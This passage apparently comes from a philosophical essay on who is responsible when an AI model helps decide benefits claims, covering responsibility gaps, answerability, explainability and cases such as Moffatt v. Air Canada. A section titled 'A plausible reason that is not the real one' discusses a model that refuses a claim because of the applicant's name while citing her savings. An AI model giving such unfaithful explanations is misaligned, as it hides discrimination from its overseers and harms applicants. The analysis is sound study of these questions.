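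Semler divides responsiveness into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He must notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his decision because of it. None of these seems to require feeling anything. Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of moral reasons. Semler answers that people often follow their moral reasoning without feeling that pull, or against what they feel. She finds it hard to see why the robot would not deserve credit if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason. Some kinds of praise would be out of place, such as praise meant to make it happy.

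Semler takes her description of moral understanding from Alison Hills, who includes the ability to conclude that an act is wrong from the reason why it is wrong, and to do the same in a similar case. So Semler's robot must be able to infer, but it need not infer every conclusion it acts on. This connects inference to responsibility better than the first premise of the argument from inference does, because it lets people answer for forgetting a birthday without making everything that affects the world responsible.

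Semler's argument shows at most that a machine like this is possible. She does not claim that existing systems have concepts, and she stipulates that her robot has beliefs and desires. Keshet could accept her conclusion about the imaginary robot and still deny that any transformer is like it.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, tries to identify responsible systems by their behaviour, because he doubts that researchers will soon be able to read beliefs and desires from a network. He thinks a system can be accountable if it is sufficiently committed to the relevant norms. A commitment is more than a disposition, since someone may be committed to giving to charity and still fail to give, provided that she criticises herself and tries to do better.

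He proposes *meta-reflection* as evidence of commitment. A system has this capacity, relative to a goal, if it changes its strategy when its resources change, so that it still does as well as those resources allow. Suppose an engineer cuts the maximum length of a model's reasoning trace from 2,000 tokens to 200. A model committed to checking eligibility might skip its summary of the applicant's career and still compare the applicant's savings with the eligibility limit. Another might start with the same summary and run out of tokens before it reached the savings.

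Commitments can also differ in strength. One vegan eats meat when she is hungry and nothing else is available, while another eats it only when starving on a desert island. Fleig-Goldstein calls one commitment stronger than another if the conditions that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. If only time pressure defeats one model's checking, and either time pressure or rude applicants can defeat another's, the first model has the stronger commitment. If only time pressure defeats one and only rudeness defeats the other, his definition doesn't rank them.

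The test is useful, but Fleig-Goldstein's claim that meta-reflection is *sufficient* for a normative commitment is doubtful. He holds that a system that shows meta-reflection towards winning at chess is committed to winning. So a chess program that searches fewer moves when its clock runs low would seem to have at least a weak commitment to winning, although it never criticises itself for losing. The test can identify systems that pursue a goal flexibly, but it can't distinguish a system that treats the goal as something it *ought* to achieve from one that is just good at achieving it.

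### What would still differ if a model could infer

Even if better experiments showed that a model did infer its refusals from the savings, it would still differ from the caseworker in at least four ways. These differences do not all affect the same kind of responsibility.

It would be unclear which copy or version was responsible. A thousand copies may handle claims at once, and the developer may replace them all with a new version before an applicant complains. The new version could defend the old refusal only as a new caseworker might defend her predecessor's decision. Smith does not require people to remember their reasons, so a model's lack of memory would not excuse it, but she does require that the judgement be its own. The problem therefore affects answerability. It also affects accountability, because a sanction on one copy may not affect the others. It matters less for attributability,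 because all copies of a version have the same weights, so a bias against foreign names could belong to the version as a whole.

A model may also have nothing to lose from a sanction. Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, argues that the most basic dispute about responsibility concerns the role of deserved harm. If being accountable means being able to deserve to suffer for what one did, a system that nothing can harm is not accountable. This doesn't rule out answerability, because an applicant can ask for a justification from someone who has nothing to lose.

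Other people set a model's dispositions and can reset them. Parents and teachers shape a caseworker's character too, but nobody can make her lenient and then restore her earlier strictness at will. If a developer can do this to a model, the model's strictness may reflect the developer more than the model, which weakens attributability. On Fischer's account, this control also weakens accountability, because the mechanism may not be the model's own. It need not affect answerability, because Smith's condition concerns whether an attitude reflects the agent's judgement, regardless of where that judgement came from.

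Finally, nobody knows whether a model can feel remorse. This matters most for accountability, because in Shoemaker's view anger is a demand that the wrongdoer appreciate what he has done, and it makes sense only if he can. It may also matter for answerability, since Shoemaker thinks a person who can't regret choosing one option over another isn't a proper target for criticism of that choice. Talbert doubts that blame always depends on such a response. People stay angry with the dead, and with committed torturers who will never see what was wrong with torture. But the dead could once have understood the complaint against them, and the torturers may still have a dormant capacity to do so. A model's written apology is not good evidence that it has ever had that capacity.

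## Who answers when a system supplies the reason

If the model lacks one of the capacities that responsibility requires, it is not responsible for refusing the claim, but the applicant still wants someone to answer for the refusal. She could turn to the official who signed the letter, the benefits office that employs him, or the company that built the model. The official may say that he followed the model, the office may say that it trusted the company, and the company may say that nobody could have predicted what the model would do with her file.

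### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes all of these excuses are valid. He starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an act only if she knew the relevant facts about it (the knowledge condition) and could choose freely among suitable alternatives (the control condition).

With ordinary machines, these conditions usually identify someone as responsible. A man who lights a candle in the normal way and burns his house down is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. Matthias thinks an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying how the machine will behave.

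Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic by trial and error, and they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale. The wait was not a defect either, because learning by trial and error involves making some errors. Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for such cases, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to be justly held responsible for them.

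People already accept some accidents that are nobody's fault. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician on Earth steers it by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. Matthias expected learning machines to make such losses common. He also thought people would keep using these machines because simpler programs could not do the same work.

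The benefits model only partly fits this argument. Its weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it, so unlike the lifts, it doesn't change in use. Its developers still can't easily predict what it will do with a particular file, and Matthias also relies on this opacity. But the office had a simpler option. An ordinary program can compare £19,000 with £16,000 in one line of code, and if the line is wrong, the programmer is responsible in the traditional way. An office that uses a language model for that comparison gives up control it could have kept.

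In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) report a more general objection of this kind, that people who deploy a system they can expect to be unpredictable are responsible for deploying it. The usual reply is that avoiding such systems would also do harm once they perform better overall. This reply might justify using a model to interpret a confusing set of cash deposits, if the office had evidence that the model did this better than caseworkers.

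### Too many people to ask

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) describes the opposite difficulty, that too many people are responsible. Kiener focuses on answerability and proposes a sufficient condition for it. Someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child through bad luck. Drivers have a duty to guard against accidents and he has caused one, so on Kiener's view the child's parents may demand that he answer for it. Shoemaker holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects no judgement of his.

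Kiener supports his view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason persists when someone fails to act on it. A father who had a reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver took every precaution, but he still failed to achieve what the precautions were for. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents again. Kiener thinks that strict answerability best explains what the driver owes them, though he admits that this argument is not conclusive. A critic could say that the driver owes the parents sympathy and an account of what happened without being responsible for it. But a passenger in the cab would owe them that much too, and the driver does seem to owe them more.

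AI systems usually have many contributors. In another of Kiener's examples, Carol wrote the software for a self-driving car, and the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. Together, the software's mistake and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener counts Carol and Dan as each answerable for the whole crash, since the involvement of one doesn't excuse the other. A small contribution may weaken the obligation to answer, but it doesn't remove it.

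Someone who provided only an unused backup is not answerable for the outcome, because the backup didn't cause it. The office's filter changes approvals to refusals when savings exceed £16,000. When the model itself refuses such a claim, the filter is an unused backup, so whoever wrote it doesn't answer for the refusal.

The office itself meets Kiener's condition, if an organisation can meet it at all. It installed the model, so it contributed to every refusal that follows from the model's use, and it has a duty to guard against wrongful ones. It would be answerable even if it had tested the model thoroughly. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands, where it is hard to say which of many contributors is responsible, or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. For the office, the question about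 groups matters more. If groups can't be responsible, the applicant has to look for the managers who chose and tested the model.

Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsible people is itself a problem, because it isn't feasible to make all of them answer and singling out a few would be arbitrary. But the applicant has good reasons to start with the office, which received her claim and can reopen her file. Kiener also suggests that someone can take responsibility by declaring it, which gives others permission to hold them answerable without injustice. The office could print such a declaration in every letter.

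The greater weakness of his account is that it requires so little of an answer. Kiener says that when the facts are clear, it may be enough for the driver to reply that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. He adds that being answerable doesn't require a detailed explanation. If the office gave the applicant that reply, she would have someone who must answer her, but she still wouldn't know whether the model had refused her because of her name.

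She might also want someone to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports several kinds of responsibility gap, including a gap in culpability, where nobody justly deserves the blame, and a gap that arises because people can't trace or explain what a complex system did. Strict answerability fills neither gap. Kiener replies that if people could reliably demand answers from one another, it is unclear why they would also need someone to blame. Inquiries would sometimes find fault, and blame would then be appropriate, but nobody should look for it in advance.

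### Human control is weak too

Vallor and Vierkant think the debate has concentrated on the wrong conditions, since people often lack knowledge and control of their own acts too. They cite research on how hunger, tiredness and stereotypes affect decisions without anyone noticing, and on people's tendency to invent reasons for what they have done, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute how well some of these findings replicate. Nobody concludes that misunderstanding her own motives frees the prejudiced caseworker of responsibility. If imperfect knowledge and control do not create a responsibility gap when a person decides, they can't fully explain the gap when a machine is involved.

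This argument assumes that people are right to hold one another responsible despite these limits. Vallor and Vierkant defend the assumption with the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer's account, which says that we hold people responsible mainly to make them more responsible in future. Vallor and Vierkant compare responsible agency to competent mountain biking, a skill that needs constant practice, and contrast it with a fixed trait such as lactose intolerance. Other people's indignation and gratitude help keep someone in practice.

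Vallor and Vierkant then imagine a doctor whose wrong diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. Even in hindsight, she can't say why she read the symptoms as she did. She is still clearly responsible, and she may lose her reputation and her confidence. In a second version, the patient uploads his test results to an automated system, and the only medical professional involved checks a sample of its diagnoses from time to time. This professional knows less about the diagnosis than the doctor did, but Vallor and Vierkant argue that the most important difference is that the patient's anger can't affect him as it would affect her. They call this a *vulnerability gap*.

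Their account explains why a letter from an unnamed team would not satisfy the applicant, but it underestimates how much the other two conditions matter. The doctor could have looked at the symptoms again, whereas the professional who samples results may never have seen this patient's result. Suppose the benefits office tried to close the vulnerability gap by naming one official in each letter and docking his pay for every wrongful refusal. He would have plenty to lose, but if he couldn't tell which refusals were wrongful, he could protect himself only by approving everyone or leaving the job. Vallor and Vierkant say that holding people responsible is justified only while they are not helpless to improve, and this official would be helpless. He has to know something about why the model recommends what it does before he can learn anything from the applicant's anger.

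### When Herbert and the system disagree

In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) give the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who makes the final decision on job applicants with the help of a recommendation system. The system recommends rejecting April because she is a Black woman. An independent body has accredited the system, and Herbert justifiably believes that it has no such bias, so he follows the recommendation. Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that he needs the system's reasons.

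Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he doesn't know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues compare such cases to someone turning on a light and, by an unforeseeable accident, electrocuting a neighbour. They hold that a person is responsible for an act under a certain description only if she is in a position to know that the description applies. So Herbert is responsible for rejecting April, but not for discriminating against her.

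They think it matters that someone is blameworthy for the discrimination, so Kiener's answerability would not satisfy them. They compare April with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible in either case, the two women are in the same moral position. But people built and used the system that harmed April, and it seems that one of them should have to acknowledge the wrong and make amends. A manager who can be blamed also has an incentive to decide carefully. The developers are often poor candidates for blame, because they may not have been able to foresee the result, or may have built the least biased system possible and it still produced a few biased results.

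The argument for explanations is strongest when the person and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April among the best three for her experience, good grades from Yale and knowledge of a foreign language, but the system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Since Herbert can't tell which, Baum and colleagues say that any choice he makes is arbitrary. Even if he secretly wanted to harm the company, he wouldn't know whether to reject April or keep her. If he and the system agree, its recommendation is pointless, because he would have made the same decision without it. An unexplained recommendation is therefore either useless or undermines his responsibility for the decision.

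The claim about agreement is too strong. Suppose that Herbert and the system each misjudge one candidate in ten, that their mistakes are independent, and that each judgement is a yes or no. Out of 100 candidates, they will both judge 81 correctly and both misjudge one. When they agree, they are wrong about once in 82 cases, so agreement gives Herbert good reason to be more confident. The benefit would be smaller if the system had learned from Herbert's past decisions and shared his mistakes.

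Herbert also doesn't have to choose blindly when they disagree. He could telephone April's referees, or change her name on the form and run the system again. Baum and colleagues accept that a track record can sometimes settle the matter, and they present explanations as one good way to secure responsibility, not always the only one. Their argument does show that he needs some access to what led to the recommendation, such as a stated reason or a test with a different name on the form.

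### What a useful explanation has to contain

Baum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement that an explanation should help resolve. Herbert and the system may differ on the facts, such as how much experience April has, or they may differ on what the same facts count for.

They illustrate the latter with a version of the story in which April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree, and also as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who is not very scrupulous, agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. Suppose he learns only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He can't tell from this whether the bribe cancelled a reason to hire her, was a reason against her, or both. He needs to know which facts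 the system treated as reasons, how much weight it gave them, and which facts cancelled or weakened others.

The official in the benefits office needs the same information. If the model recommends a refusal because of weekly cash deposits, and the file also mentions a savings club, he has to know whether the model failed to account for the club or accounted for it and still classified the deposits as suspicious.

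Baum and colleagues use a system's "reasons" to mean the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, without claiming that the system reasons as people do. They insist that an explanation refer to information that actually contributed, "and not to confabulations". Yet one method they suggest takes the reasons from a simpler model built to imitate the system on similar cases, and such a model can give the same recommendations for different reasons. If nearly all the foreign applicants in a set of files also had savings above the limit, a simple model that used only savings would closely imitate a system that used only names, and its explanation would cite the savings. To find out whether that explanation was correct, someone would have to test the original system on files in which the names and the savings did not go together.

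### A plausible reason that is not the real one

The hint experiments found that models often leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced their answer. Suppose the model recommends a refusal because of the applicant's name but gives her savings as the reason. The official finds this convincing and signs. Whether the false explanation makes him more or less responsible depends on what he could check himself.

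Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, says that a human reviewer can't justify a result if nobody understands how the system reached it. At best, he can explain why people used the system. That is true of a reviewer who has only the system's result. But if the official looks at the bank statement, sees £19,000 and applies the rule, he can justify the refusal on his own grounds, whatever led the model to recommend it, and he is as responsible as the honest caseworker.

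The official could still be helping the office to discriminate. Suppose 100 applicants have savings above the limit, and 50 of them have foreign names. The model recommends refusing all 50 applicants with foreign names, but only 30 of the others. The official checks the 80 refusals, finds the rules support every one, and signs them. Nobody checks the 20 approvals. Every refusal letter is correct and gives a ground the official accepted, yet the office has treated the two groups differently. He would notice this only if he checked the approvals too.

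The official is in a different position if he can't check the reason. Suppose the model recommends refusing a woman's claim because her cash deposits "suggest undeclared work", when it actually responded to her name. The deposits are real, and he finds the suspicion reasonable. By Baum and colleagues' condition, he is responsible for refusing the claim but not for discriminating, since he was in no position to know about it. He would have been responsible for that too if the model had given its real reason and he had signed anyway. The false reason therefore makes him less blameworthy. It may also leave him worse informed than no reason at all, because with an unexplained recommendation he would at least have known that he didn't know its basis.

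His answerability doesn't shrink in the same way. By signing, he committed himself to defending the suspicion, which he can't do just by pointing to the model. On Kiener's account, he also remains answerable for the discrimination, because he contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it.

This gives the office a bad incentive, because an accurate explanation would sometimes make its officials blameworthy, whereas a plausible one would protect them. Babushkina's argument in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* limits that protection. She asks what someone owes before making a decision with AI, not whom to blame afterwards. In her example, you have to decide whether to adopt an animal you can't see, and a classification system tells you how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs.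 She argues that you have a duty to evaluate your reasons for believing the system. If you let your own knowledge deteriorate by relying on it, you may be to blame for that, unless someone has deceived or forced you.

The official's share of the blame therefore depends partly on what he can be expected to suspect. If the vendor assured the office that the stated reasons were accurate, and nobody had tested them, the vendor bears more of the blame and the official less. If the office has told him that such reasons sometimes omit what influenced the answer, he can no longer simply trust them. But he needs the means to act on his doubt. Buddeberg says a reviewer must understand the system, be able to weigh the moral and legal issues, and be free of time pressure. An official who signs 400 letters in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 67 seconds for each. If the office set that pace, it is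 more to blame than he is for what he missed.

### What the law requires of a stated reason

Moral responsibility and legal liability do not always coincide. Baum and colleagues point out that the law can make a car's registered keeper pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. Courts and legislators have also reached different answers about what a machine-written reason is worth to the person who receives it.

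In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter from the tax office that appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 in settlement of his debt, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office later said he still owed interest. An officer had entered details into a computer system, which produced the letter from a template, but he had not decided to waive the interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. Nobody had concluded that the interest should be waived, so the taxpayer had no decision to rely on.

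Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, since machines can now carry out part or all of the process without human thought. The majority's test resembles the philosophers' requirement that a conclusion rest on something the thinker has done. If a benefits office's decisions were judged by the majority's test, an applicant could lose an approval she had every reason to believe was genuine. Her need to rely on the approval letter is a good argument for Kerr's view, which people can accept without believing that the computer inferred anything.

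European law focuses on what the system did with a person's data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the applicant was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. This kind of explanation left Herbert unsure what role the bribe had played, but it would tell a refused applicant whether £12,000 in savings would have made a difference.

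Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. It covers decisions that seriously affect a person and relied on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The right has little practical use until an office has to treat its system as high-risk.

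American credit law comes closest to requiring a faithful reason. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. According to the official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of a car lowered someone's score, the lender has to disclose that, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her reliability. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. The prejudiced caseworker's letter would break this rule, although everything in it about the savings is true. So would a lender whose model produced a plausible explanation that left out a principal factor.

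The law can also hold an organisation responsible for what its system tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the website correctly said that the airline did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements, and the tribunal in British Columbia understood it to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot meant what it wrote, or whether it could mean anything, to order Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.
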